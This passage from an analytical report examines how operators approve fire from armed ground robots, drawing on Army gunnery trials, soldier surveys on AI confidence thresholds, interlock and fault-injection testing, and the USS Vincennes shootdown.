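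The calculation also has no obvious place for a correct refusal, because it starts from a kill time, and a man whom the crew rightly left alone doesn't have one. Evaluators could penalize a crew for shooting a farmer, perhaps as hazardous conduct, but only if the range includes figures of farmers. The published score tables from Wingman and Fort Carson contain no count of correct refusals.

The Army has good reasons to test gunnery this way. An armoured vehicle crew that is slow to fire may not survive, and a shot that misses its target can hit somebody else. A qualification score shows that a crew can handle its weapon, a skill the crew of any armed UGV needs, but it doesn't measure how well the crew chooses its targets.

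### The live-fire week at Fort Benning

Each crew made seven runs over four days, with seven engagements in each run. In dry runs, the crews rehearsed the engagements with an empty gun. In blank runs, the gun made a noise but fired no bullets. For the live runs, an Army safety memorandum barred firing on the move, so the engineers put blocks under the robot's wheels while the gun was loaded.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Average score out of 700 | Engagements that qualified |
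|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 | 591 | 44 of 56 |
| Blank | 2 | 599 | 12 of 14 |
| Live, with the robot stationary | 4 | 344 | 11 of 28 |

The crews qualified in 79 per cent of dry engagements but only 39 per cent of live ones. Part of the difference comes from how the evaluators timed the runs. In dry engagements no bullets hit the targets, so the time depended on when the commander judged that the gun would have hit. In live ones, crews had to hit the target with a gun that often didn't work properly.

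On the first live-fire day, each crew failed to fire in three of its seven engagements. Schaefer and colleagues list misfires, wrong distances and a gunner who had no control of the weapon, so these failures were probably breakdowns rather than decisions to hold fire. The evaluators marked these engagements "did not fire" and added nothing to the total for them. A crew that had held its fire for a good reason might well have received the same mark.

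Some of the faults would have affected a gunner trying to carry out an approval correctly. On the last day, the gun jumped upwards on the soldiers' screen three times while the gunner was pulling the trigger. It also fired at too high an angle, which led to a ceasefire. In one of the marines' live engagements, the gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. If a gun does this, an operator who sees a villager step into the line of fire may not be able to stop the burst.

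At least some of the jumping happened because the crews switched the gun to safe after every engagement, and between targets within one, as they had been trained to do. The engineers hadn't expected this. When a gunner disarmed the gun and then squeezed the handle to move it, the system entered a surveillance mode that raised the barrel. Arming it again moved both the gun and the camera. The engineers turned the mode off after the crews' habit exposed the problem.

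The crews also complained that, to mark an object as friendly or hostile on the display, the commander had to go through several menus and press several buttons. They wanted the sensor operator to be able to do this while measuring the distance. In a 5-second approval window, a commander may not have time to label a farmer as a civilian, even after recognising him.

Crew members also found the video windows too small. The gunner's picture froze at times, and once it went completely blurry at full zoom, which a gunner would use to tell a spade from a rifle. The gun's sight had no daytime camera. No participants reported having too much information, and they asked for more. They also said they trusted the robot less after losing contact with it, and some felt unsafe because the gun was unreliable. When the link failed, they got an error message about the failure but no instructions on what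 to do next.

The robot's software for finding and tracking targets was off throughout the live firing. In the simulator, the crews had liked being able to send the gun straight to a target that the sensor operator had marked, and they asked for the same feature on the range. The engineers left it off because an elevation fault made it point inaccurately, so the gunner aimed by hand. The live firing was the most realistic part of the trial, but it provides no evidence on automation bias because the software never nominated a target.

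The runs also became more predictable. The score table lists the same seven engagements for every run, and the soldiers' dry scores rose from 519 on the first day to 677 on the last. They were getting used to the equipment, but they may also have been learning where and when the targets would appear. A crew that knows the next figure will be an enemy doesn't need to decide whether to shoot. Two participants asked for more varied courses and targets, and the feedback included a warning that too much practice on one scenario can make crews overconfident.

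### Cadets with half the time

The later Wingman simulator study comes closer to an experiment on time pressure. Schaefer and colleagues analysed the results of 24 West Point cadets in 12 pairs. One cadet in each pair drove the virtual robot and the other operated its gun, this time with help from the targeting software. After 5 minutes of instruction and an untimed practice run, the pairs completed five engagements with targets exposed for 100 seconds, then five with the Army's standard 50 seconds.

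Halving the exposure time did not lower the scores. The average was 61 out of 100 with 100 seconds and 65 with 50 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pairs qualified in 27 of 60 engagements in the first exercise and 31 of 60 in the second. They also rated the second exercise as less mentally demanding.

Time pressure may still do harm. Every pair did the slower exercise first, so their extra practice by the second could have hidden any harm from the shorter time limit. That limit was also fairly long. In the second exercise, the pairs took an average of about 26 seconds from noticing a target to hitting it, roughly half the time available.

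The time to the first shot gives a better idea of how long the whole sequence takes. After noticing a target, the pairs took an average of about 32 seconds to fire in the first exercise and 20 in the second. The man in the village lane is in view for 8 seconds, so he would have been gone long before the average pair fired. Trained soldiers with better controls should be faster, but the comparison shows how much a gunnery range differs from a brief encounter. One comment from the Fort Benning trial was that "most firefights are over in 10s".

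The cadets also needed a commander's approval to fire. When the gunner reported a target, the commander checked it and gave the order. The commander was a retired master gunner on the research team, who knew how to respond so that the mission would succeed. The cadets still decided when to pull the trigger, but the commander who authorised the shot was not a subject of the experiment.

The team's audio recordings allowed the researchers to note when a crew first acquired a target and when the commander gave the order to fire. The time between the two is a rough measure of how long an approval takes, but the published figures cover only the times to the first shot and the first hit. In this study, the measure would mostly have described one experienced man's habits, but it would be very useful with ordinary crews.

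The cadet gunners rated their trust in the weapon's autonomy at an average of 4.4 out of 7, while most of the study's ratings of readiness, confidence and trust fell between 5.3 and 5.8. In the second exercise, pairs that hit their targets sooner tended to trust the weapon more. This finding is tentative because there were only 12 pairs, but it is plausible, since people tend to trust a tool that helps them do well. The risk is that a crew comes to trust the software's choice of targets because the gun shoots quickly and accurately.

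### Fort Carson, 2020

The Fort Carson experiment used robotic combat vehicles, UGVs that the Army was developing to fight alongside crewed armoured vehicles. Soldiers controlled them from inside a modified armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on 12 soldiers from one platoon. Eight were drivers and gunners for the robotic vehicles, and four operated the crewed ones. All had trained first in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

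Evaluators recorded video and audio of each live-fire run and entered the times on the Army's standard score sheet. Brewer and colleagues describe a course of ten engagements but give scores for only seven.

| Crew | Engagements with 70 points or more | Scores below 100 | Total out of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 7 | One 89 | 689 (published as 684) |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | One zero | 600 |
| 6 | 7 of 7 | One 85 | 685 |
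| 7 | 3 of 7 | Three zeros, a 5 and a 94 | 299 |

The crews reached 70 points in 23 of the 28 engagements. Two years earlier, Wingman's crews qualified in 11 of 28 with live ammunition. The equipment, training and courses differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. Crew 7, the least experienced, had a low total, which Brewer and colleagues blame on its slowness in identifying and then destroying targets.

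The scores show little about judgement. Crew 7 may have been slow because it couldn't find the targets, struggled with the controls, or was being careful, and its zeros would be the same in each case. An instructor could find out which by playing back the recordings and asking the crew. If the instructor just told the crew to speed up, its scores might improve while its decisions got worse.

The drivers and gunners of the robotic vehicles both rated them below neutral for trustworthiness and safety. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the drivers gave their vehicles 1.6 for trustworthiness and 1.9 for safety, and the gunners gave them 3.5 and 3.7. The soldiers also rated their trust in the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the drivers' average was 26 and the gunners' was 51, though individual answers varied widely.

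The soldiers could score highly despite their low trust in the technology because they did many tasks by hand. They were slow to adopt it even after substantial training, partly because it was unfinished and sometimes failed for no clear reason. A near-perfect gunnery score is therefore poor evidence that soldiers and software work well together, since the soldiers may have left much of the software unused.

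This distrust may protect against automation bias, since soldiers who think a machine is unreliable should be less inclined to approve whatever it proposes. But the ratings covered the vehicles and their cameras, not the accuracy of target nominations. Distrust can also fade as equipment improves, and the trials do not show how these soldiers would behave after a month with a recogniser that was nearly always right.

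The gunners also had a low opinion of the vehicles' self-driving ability, although they hadn't used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up this opinion from the drivers. Operators could pick up an opinion of the target-recognition software from their crewmates in the same way.

In transcripts of four runs, words such as "look" and "saw" made up about 6 to 8 per cent of what most crews said, compared with about 2.7 per cent in ordinary language. The figure was about 4 per cent in the lowest-scoring run. Four runs are too few to establish a pattern, and a crew can say "look" without asking whether a person is armed. For an approval test, it would be more useful to search the transcripts for moments when someone questioned the choice of target.

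### What soldiers say they need from an AI

Gunnery trials record what soldiers do but not what they would accept. Between December 2023 and September 2024, an Army research laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal used questionnaires to ask soldiers what they would accept, both at several exercises and online. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

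In the most relevant questionnaire, 22 people said how confident an AI would have to be before they would act on its output. They answered separately for a human target, a four-legged robot and a vehicle, and for different stages between finding a target and attacking it. Respondents wanted at least 60 per cent confidence, and the average was between 70 and 80 per cent.

Mezzacappa and colleagues report that range for all the targets and stages together, so the published figures don't show whether soldiers wanted more certainty before shooting a person than before shooting a robot, or before firing than before taking a closer look. An average of 75 per cent could come from people who want to be 60 per cent certain before pointing a camera and 90 per cent certain before opening fire.

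Respondents to a separate open-ended questionnaire, which 88 people completed, demanded much more. They wanted an AI to tell friends from enemies with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Suggested standards went as high as 100 per cent accuracy for friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire.

The threshold rule from the section on theory shows how far apart these standards are. If the AI's stated confidence is accurate and a soldier has no other evidence, 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1 that the object is a target. Firing then makes sense only if a wrong engagement is no more than three times as bad as a missed target. At 90 per cent, the odds are 9 to 1. The commander in the earlier example, who considered shooting a farmer ten times worse than letting a fighter go, would need about 91 per cent. Requiring 100 per cent implies that no number of missed fighters would justify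 one mistake, and a soldier who required it would never fire on a real recogniser's output alone.

Soldiers may not have meant any of this. A gunner might accept 75 per cent from the software because he expects to look for himself before firing. He might also read "75 per cent" as a general mark of quality rather than as a prediction that one such nomination in four will be wrong. Mezzacappa and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small. They also say some questions were hard to read and future surveys should separate semi-autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones.

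Respondents' opinions on autonomous weapons ranged from refusing to ever use them to letting an AI identify and engage targets by itself. Some would accept them only if a human supervised, gave permission or pulled the trigger. Respondents were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and detection than for killing. They wanted to know how the system distinguished friend from foe and how often it had succeeded on similar missions, and they valued the experience of soldiers who had used it in difficult conditions.

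The soldiers also wanted to control lethal force, but they didn't want the controls to be burdensome. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of slides on the same research, lists emergency stops and a clear display of the system's status among their requests. One comment was "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". A careful approval step makes these wishes hard to reconcile, because taking an extra look to protect a farmer adds to the operator's work.

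Stated preferences are a poor guide to what people do in a hurry. A soldier who says in a questionnaire that he needs 90 per cent confidence might approve a nomination marked 60 when he has three seconds left and a friend at the checkpoint. Another might refuse one marked 95 because he can see that the supposed weapon is a spade. To compare stated thresholds with actual decisions, testers would have to ask soldiers for their threshold, then show them nominations with different confidence levels and record which ones they approved.

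The same laboratory has begun to collect evidence on behaviour. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, including a tabletop war game, mock battles, a virtual environment and live firing. During the mock battles, researchers attached cameras and microphones to soldiers and followed them for a month. In the virtual environment, 26 soldiers used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot while researchers measured how they performed and how much they relied on the equipment. The paper doesn't give the results on reliance because the team was still analysing its data.

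Equipment failures disrupted both the live firing and a parallel drone exercise. Six soldiers trained on the four-legged robot and were meant to fire live rounds from it at stationary targets, but the robot malfunctioned, and only four managed to adjust the sights and complete a round of practice. The parallel exercise, in which drones dropped training rounds, ended when all three drones had broken. An army that wants hundreds of approval decisions from each operator will need more durable weapons or a simulator that reproduces their faults.

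Trust was also difficult to measure. The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones came mostly from civilians or inexperienced young soldiers. The answers fell into four groups. One reflected whether the device followed the mission plan and worked properly, another whether it seemed negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because positive statements about trust counted against it. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. A rise in such a score wouldn't show that soldiers had become better at spotting a false nomination.

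### Demonstrations with newer robots

More recent demonstrations have moved towards fewer operators and more robots. A British trial in 2025 put one operator in charge of three vehicles. An approval step that works for one vehicle can fail for three. Suppose each vehicle nominates a target every 15 seconds and the operator needs 6 seconds to decide on each one. With one vehicle, the operator is busy 40 per cent of the time. With three, a nomination arrives every 5 seconds on average, the rate at which the operator in the earlier queue example fell behind. A fair test would therefore have to include moments when all three vehicles are waiting for a decision at once.

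CODiAQ, an armed four-legged robot, received clearance for operational testing in 2026, but the clearance is not evidence of how soldiers will perform in the tests. The earlier trouble with a four-legged robot also suggests that, before studying approvals, testers should check that the gun holds its aim long enough for them to trace a wrong hit to the operator's decision rather than a loose sight.

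The Fort Knox exercise of October 2026 came closer to testing the approval step itself, since operators saw cropped images and approved simulated shots. The laboratory experiments raise the most concern about decisions like these, where the operator has little to check. Whether such an exercise tests judgement depends on how many images show a civilian, a decoy or a man with his hands up, and on how many of those shots the operator refuses.

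## Testing the safety interlocks

An operator's refusal to approve fire protects the person targeted only if the gun then does not fire. Safety interlocks are hardware and software barriers meant to ensure this by preventing firing unless certain conditions hold. Testers can check most interlocks thousands of times without a human operator, so the evidence on them could be far stronger than the evidence on operators. But most of what the Pentagon and the US Army have published on interlocks is design advice and test procedures, not results.

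### Barriers between a command and a shot

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives general rules, called precepts, for unmanned systems of every kind. Programmes may depart from the precepts, but they should record why, and the official responsible for accepting the risk should review the decision.

Under the guide, firing should take at least two messages, one to arm the weapon and one to fire it, each requiring a separate action by the controller, so that a single knocked button or corrupted message can't fire the gun. The robot should also be able to tell the order in which the controller issued the messages, since they may arrive in a different order. Suppose an operator approves fire on one man, but a radio relay delays the message for ten seconds, during which the operator disarms the gun and arms it again for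 someone else. If the old approval arrives just after the new arming message, a robot that relied on arrival order would accept the pair. If the messages are numbered in the order they were issued, the robot can detect that the approval is older than the arming message and reject it.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) made the two-message rule a separate precept and used the word "shall". The 2021 guide puts the rule under a broader precept and uses "should". A study for the 2007 guide reviewed more than 115 policies, standards and similar documents and found that neither department nor service policy addressed the two-message rule, aborting an operation, or obeying only valid commands.

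Two messages don't guarantee that a human made the decision. The 2021 guide allows the controller to be software, and a weapon may fire with the software's consent if an operator has set or verified the criteria beforehand. An army that wants a human in the loop must therefore require the firing message to come from a person's action.

A valid command has to come from the authorised controller and fit the robot's current state. The Department of Defense recommends that the robot reject all other commands and alert the operator. Each weapon should also have its own identifier and ignore arming and firing commands meant for another, so that an operator controlling three robots can't fire the first robot's weapon by approving fire from the second. A genuine approval can arrive late or twice, so checking the sender doesn't show whether a command is still current.

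The guide also recommends loading weapons as late as possible and keeping power off the firing circuit until somebody intends to fire. These barriers help most when they fail independently. Suppose two barriers each fail to block a false firing signal once in 1,000 times. Both would fail together once in a million times if their failures were unrelated, but about once in 10,000 times if one failure in ten had a cause that disables both, such as a power surge. Testers therefore need to look for shared causes as well as test each barrier separately.

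No-fire zones are directions or areas into which the gun won't fire. A mechanical stop can keep the barrel from swinging towards the robot's own antenna, but only software can handle a zone that moves, such as one around a friendly patrol. One of the guide's examples is a system that used the wrong zone and fired into its own vehicle. Even a correct zone can fail if the robot's heading measurement is wrong. An error of one degree puts a bullet about 5 metres off the expected line at a range of 300 metres, so the zone needs a margin at least that wide. Testers can sweep an unloaded gun across the boundary, on slopes and after a long drive, and record where the firing signal cuts out.

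The last safeguard is an emergency stop. The US Army's *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008) requires one because radio interference, mechanical failure or bad software design has often caused UGVs to move out of control. The stop must have its own power supply and work separately from the onboard computers, and an independent observer must be able to trigger it. On an armed robot, it must disable the gun as well as the engine.

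The US Army's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010) makes clear that this independent stop may belong to the test centre and not to the robot. A robot could therefore go through a whole test programme protected by a device that it won't carry in combat. Testers should keep that device as a backup and also show that the robot's own emergency stop works.

### Ranking the hazards

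MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, ranks a hazard by how severe the result could be and how likely it is. The US Army's 2008 procedure uses the scales from an earlier edition, which have four levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and five of probability, from improbable to frequent.

A gun that fires on a lapsed approval could kill someone, so the hazard is catastrophic however rarely it happens. Suppose this failure happens once in 10,000 approvals, and each robot handles 2,000 approvals in its lifetime. Each robot would then have about an 18 per cent chance of ever failing this way, which fits the Army's definition of "remote" (unlikely but possible). A fleet of 50 such robots would fail about ten times, which fits "occasional", one level worse. A careful tester would use the worse rating because the villagers face the whole fleet.

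The standard ranks software by the severity of the harm it could contribute to and by how much control it has. The highest-ranked software can cause severe harm before a person or another system can intervene. Software ranks lower if an independent safeguard has time to act, or if a person has to complete the command. The higher the rank, the more analysis and testing the software needs, up to a review of the code.

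The software that nominates targets could arguably have a lower rank because a person has to approve each one, but this reason is weak if the operators approve nearly everything. The tracking software should rank near the top in any case, because it controls where the gun points after the approval and the operator may have less than a second to notice a mistake.

MIL-STD-882E also sets an order of preference for dealing with hazards, and the Department of Defense repeats it in its 2021 guide. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then add warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. A rule that operators must cancel quickly if a villager appears is therefore among the weakest protections. The Army's 2008 procedure also says that training is not a sufficient remedy for most safety problems.

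### The firing sequence as a state machine

Engineers can describe an interlock as a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. An armed UGV with an approval step has five main states: safe, armed, target nominated, approved and firing. After firing, it returns to the safe state. The table lists the transitions that must be impossible.

| Forbidden transition | Possible cause | Test with an inert gun |
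|---|---|---|
| From safe straight to firing | A stray signal, or a firing message without an arming message | Send each message alone and check that the firing circuit stays dead |
| From armed to firing, with no target nominated | The software reuses the last approval | Arm the gun after an earlier engagement and nominate nobody |
| From nominated to firing, without approval | The software treats silence as consent | Leave one request unanswered and refuse the next |
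| From approval of one person to firing at another | The tracker or the target numbers change | Make two figures cross after the approval |
| From approved to firing, after the approval has lapsed or the operator has cancelled it | Messages arrive late or out of order | Delay and reorder the messages |
| From a restart to any state except safe | The software restores its last state | Cut the power in every state |

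Suppose eight kinds of event can occur: arming, disarming, approval, refusal, cancellation, a lost link, a lost track and a restart. If each can occur in any of five states, there are 40 combinations, and testers can try all of them. Some faults appear only when one event follows another, such as an approval just after a restart. Testing every sequence of two events from each state takes 320 tests, which an automated rig can run overnight.

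Testers cannot check a target recogniser this thoroughly, because it can receive an almost unlimited variety of images. The Department of Defense therefore recommends "deterministic checkpoints", where an operator or simple, predictable software reviews what the complex software plans to do. Engineers can verify that a checkpoint never passes a firing command without a current approval. But if the checkpoint relies on the tracker to confirm that the target is still the man the operator approved, it will pass a command to fire at someone else when the tracker confuses the two.

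### Late, lost and outdated commands

Suppose a villager steps into the line of fire just as the gun begins a two-second burst. The picture takes 0.25 seconds to reach the operator, who takes 0.75 seconds to react, and the cancellation takes another 0.25 seconds to reach the gun and stop it. At ten rounds a second, the gun has fired 12 or 13 of its 20 rounds by then. Radio and video with no delay would prevent about five of those shots. The operator's reaction time accounts for most of the rest, so a cancel button can't be the main protection for people who step out suddenly, and shorter bursts would help more.

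A cancellation that arrives before the first shot must always take effect, even if an approval is ahead of it in the queue. A radio can also lose the cancellation, so designers can have the operator hold down a switch that sends permission to continue several times a second. The gun then stops whenever the permission stops arriving.

A gun that fires only while it keeps receiving permission will sometimes stop when it shouldn't, because radios lose messages. Suppose the control station sends permission five times a second and the radio loses one message in 20 at random. A gun that stopped at the first missing message would cut out about once every 4 seconds of firing. If it waited for three missing messages in a row, it would cut out about once every half hour of firing, but it could fire for up to 0.6 seconds, or six rounds, after the operator let go. Real radios tend to lose messages in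 bunches, so testers need to use loss patterns recorded in the kind of terrain where the robot will work.

If the link fails between the approval and the shot, the operator can no longer cancel the approval. The Department of Defense recommends that a robot enter a safe state after losing contact for a set time. If that time is 5 seconds, the robot could still fire 4 seconds after losing contact. The Picatinny rule avoids this by stopping the weapon as soon as the link drops. A designer could also void any approval immediately but let the robot wait 5 seconds before driving home. A design with two radios, like Kongsberg's, needs a separate rule for when the video fails but the approval channel still works.

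A requirement to "go to a safe state" is also too vague to test. The Pentagon defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the situation, so an armed weapon counts as safe during an engagement. Designers need to specify whether the gun loses power, where it points and who can approach it.

If the tracker switches from a fighter to a villager but keeps the same target number, the approval can still pass all these checks, because it is genuine, recent and linked to that number. The software could void the approval whenever the target disappears from view or overlaps with someone else, but then a fighter who passed behind a lamp post would need a second approval. Testers can count tracking switches by comparing the robot's track with an independent record of where each figure was. The US Army's 2008 procedure for UGVs in general requires an accurate digital model of the test course so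 that testers can make a similar comparison with the robot's own picture of its surroundings.

Even with perfect tracking, an approval can become outdated. A person running at 4 metres a second moves 6 metres if 1.5 seconds pass between the image and the shot:

distance moved = speed × age of the image when the gun fires

In the lane example, the radio accounts for half a second of that delay, and the gun takes another second to swing and steady. The runner covers 6 metres in that time. The gun may follow him accurately, but he could have gone through a doorway or into a group of children, and he may have dropped his rifle on the way. If the operator studied a single still image for 4 seconds before approving, the runner would have covered another 16 metres.

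An approval therefore needs to expire once the target has moved a set distance, and the distance chosen affects which approvals lapse before the gun is ready. Under a limit of 3 metres, approval to fire on the runner would lapse after 0.75 seconds, before the gun was ready. Approval to fire on a man walking at 1.4 metres a second would still stand when the gun was ready, because he would have moved only about 2 metres.

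The time limit has to start when the camera takes the picture. If it starts when the approval reaches the robot, a two-second limit could let the robot fire based on a picture ten seconds old. The Department of Defense suggests including time stamps with sensor data during target selection, which would let the robot check the picture's age.

### How much delay a gunner can tolerate

Latency is the delay between an event at one end of the control link and its appearance or effect at the other. Robert Testa's team at Picatinny aimed for a maximum video latency of 250 milliseconds, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Killer Robots*. Testa said that at about that point, people start to notice that the crosshairs don't respond at once when they move the joystick.

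In 250 milliseconds, the runner moves 1 metre and the gun fires two or three rounds. The 250-millisecond figure is a design goal for the video delay alone, and does not show that the team achieved it or how many more shots would miss at that delay. The time between image and shot can be several times longer, as in the lane example, even if the video meets the goal.

Testers could measure how video delay affects gunnery by adding known delays, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 second, while gunners engage moving targets. They should count misses and the rounds each gunner fires after a signal to stop. The delay should keep changing during some runs, since a gunner can learn to allow for a constant one.

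The US Army's published method for timing commands, from 2010, covers driving. Testers record when the operator issues a command and when the vehicle begins to respond, with an allowed timing error of 0.1 seconds. That is accurate enough for steering, but in 0.1 seconds a machine gun fires a round and the runner moves 40 centimetres. An armed test needs finer timing and a single clock for all the equipment, which Wingman's testers lacked.

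### Creating faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see how a system responds. An armed UGV needs this more than an unarmed one, but the Army's public procedures contain little guidance on doing it with a weapon fitted. The 2008 and 2010 documents refer testers to another procedure for weaponised UGVs, TOP 02-2-542. The Army had not written it in 2008 and does not appear to have published it since, though a restricted version may exist. For aircraft, however, the US Army's *Weaponized Manned/Unmanned Aircraft* (2013) is publicly listed.

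In 2018, a safety briefing hosted by the American defence-industry association NDIA listed fail-safe autonomy and checking autonomous functions among the areas that had no meaningful safety guidance. The Pentagon's 2021 guide advises on both but sets no requirements for how to test them.

The US Army's 2010 test for a failing radio link is a good starting point. Testers restrain the robot or confine it to a closed area, and connect it to the control station by cable through a device that weakens the signal. They weaken the signal step by step until the link fails. They leave it off for 3 minutes or for 20 per cent longer than the programmed waiting time, whichever is longer, in case the robot does something undocumented. They then strengthen the signal in steps half as large, waiting 30 seconds after each, and record what happens when contact returns.

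Testers should pay particular attention to what happens when an armed robot regains contact, because old messages may arrive all at once. They can approve a target, cut the link, move the target and restore the link. The robot should then request a new approval.

In the first tests, testers can replace the gun's firing circuit with a recorder that logs each signal that would have fired a shot. They can then move on to an unloaded gun, blanks and finally live rounds. At each stage they can delay, drop, duplicate or reorder messages. They can also restart the robot or the control station in every state. The Department of Defense recommends that every restart lead to a known and confirmed safe state, so earlier approvals must no longer count after a restart.

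Testers should try cancelling at every point in the sequence. If 1.5 seconds pass between the approval and the shot, they can cancel at 30 moments, 0.05 seconds apart. Testing each moment 20 times takes 600 runs, or 5 hours at 30 seconds a run. The results show the last moment at which a cancellation still works, which commanders and legal reviewers need to know. That moment should vary little between runs, and a cancellation that works at 1.3 seconds on one run but fails at 0.9 seconds on another points to a fault. Even 600 runs without a fault don't prove that failure is impossible, so planners have to calculate how many runs they need for a given level of confidence.

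Testers also have to check that the robot's status reports are accurate. The Army's 2010 procedure compares a vehicle's reported speed, brake setting and other conditions with independent measurements. The same comparison on a gun would reveal a display that reads "safe" while the firing circuit has power. Under the Pentagon's guide, people should treat a robot as unsafe until they can verify that it is safe.

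Tests that use only planned faults will miss some of the problems that users cause. Wingman's crews, for example, made the gun jump by switching it to safe between targets. Soldiers should therefore use the inert system however they like for a few days, and testers should add whatever the soldiers do to the automated tests.

### Retesting after software changes

The directive requires retesting after changes, which is easier for interlocks than for operators. Regression testing means repeating old tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that worked before. The US Army requires it, along with a clear record of software versions, in all phases of UGV testing. An automated rig can repeat every interlock test after each update, so engineers don't have to guess which parts the update affected.

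That guess is often hard to make. Suppose an update improves the recogniser but makes each image take 0.3 seconds longer to reach the operator. The approval software hasn't changed, but the image is now 1.8 seconds old when the gun fires instead of 1.5, and the runner has moved 7.2 metres instead of 6. If approvals lapse once the runner has moved 7 metres, some that used to stand will lapse. If there is no such limit, the gun will fire on older information, and the old tests of the approval button will still pass.

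Software updates in the field add other risks. In 2007, the Department of Defense warned that new software might not match the robot's hardware, or might only partly load while the robot was changing state. Designers could guard against both by making the robot accept updates only when its gun is safe and unpowered, and arm only if all its software versions have passed testing together. Testers can interrupt an update halfway and check that the gun stays safe.

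Software that learns during a mission would change without an update. Under the Pentagon's 2021 guide, newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until somebody has validated it, and operators should be able to switch learning off.

The Army's safety certificates are poorly suited to a robot that receives new software every few months. Under the 2008 procedure, a Safety Release covers a particular period or event, but a Safety Confirmation, which indicates that a system is ready for fielding, is valid indefinitely. Tying the confirmation to a tested software version would make more sense.

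### Do interlocks cost lives?

Soldiers have good reason to object to anything that delays firing. When the car approaches the checkpoint at 20 metres a second, the operator has 3 seconds to decide. If arming the gun takes one of those seconds, soldiers at the checkpoint may be injured or killed as a result. Crews who find the procedure too slow may also leave the gun armed all day, which defeats the interlock.

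The barriers take very little time. A computer can check a message's number, age and sender in a few milliseconds, so removing those checks would save almost no time. Human actions and moving machinery take seconds, and designers can often rearrange these without removing a barrier.

The operator could arm the gun when a car turns onto the approach road, leaving all 3 seconds for the decision. Firing would still take two separate actions. Arming this early conflicts with the advice to energise weapons as late as possible, but the added risk is limited. If 40 cars a day approach and the gun stays armed for 30 seconds each time, it is armed for 20 minutes a day instead of 24 hours.

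The gun could also swing towards the man in the lane while the operator is still deciding. That would add a second to the approval window, and the picture would be 0.5 seconds old at the moment of firing instead of 1.5, so a runner would have moved 2 metres instead of 6. But the gun would point at people nobody had approved as targets. A faulty firing signal could kill a farmer, and a farmer who sees a machine gun turn towards him may run, which could make him look more like a fighter.

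Replacing Wingman's menus with a single button for marking an object as friendly or hostile would save more time than removing an interlock, and would have fewer drawbacks. An army that still wants to remove an interlock should first run the same scenarios with and without it, and count both the unintended shots and the attackers stopped too late.

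## What accidents and combat use show

No test can make a crew believe it is about to be killed, so evidence on how people approve fire under that belief has to come from war. The best evidence is about a warship and some missile batteries, because official investigators had recordings or wreckage to examine. There is much less evidence about armed ground robots, and it comes mostly from statements by the armies that use them and the companies that sell them.

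### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft but couldn't identify its type, so the crew had to. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by the senior officers who reviewed it. Fogarty had the ship's data tapes but not the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage.

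The crew took 7 minutes and 5 seconds from detecting the aircraft to deciding to fire. Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision. He had less than a minute to make the final choice as the aircraft came within ten miles. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, one of his two guns had fouled, and the ship was leaning in a hard turn at 30 knots.

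| | What the ship's system recorded near launch | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,900 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Movement | Climbing, as it had since take-off | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | A code of the kind civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends out a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. On the Vincennes, the area being queried did not move with the aircraft selected on the screen, and the operator left it near Bandar Abbas airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions carried signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The operator attributed the reply to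 the airliner and reported it as an F-14.

A sailor then looked for the aircraft in the published flight schedule and said there was no such flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* blames this partly on the dark room, a time-zone change and the airliner's late departure.

The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, and was shouting by the end, although his console should have shown it climbing. The air-defence officer passed this on to Rogers without checking his own readout. Rogers was watching a large screen that could not show altitude. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure they know what is happening unconsciously distort the data to fit. Fogarty thought the petty officer might also have read out the range and been misheard, or confused range with altitude.

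This was nearly the opposite of automation bias. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. A UGV operator could make the same kind of mistake if a soldier shouts over the radio that the man in the lane has a rifle when the picture shows a spade.

Waiting didn't help Rogers either. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. In the almost two minutes this gained him, he received the false reports that the aircraft was descending. More time improves a decision only if the operator or someone else uses it to get better information.

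The crew also gave too much weight to the aircraft's silence. They sent nine warnings, but only four on the civilian distress frequency, which the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor. An attacker and an unaware airliner would both have stayed silent, so the silence was weak evidence of an attack. Similarly, a farmer's failure to react to a robot's loudspeaker is weak evidence that he is hostile, because he may not hear it or understand the language.

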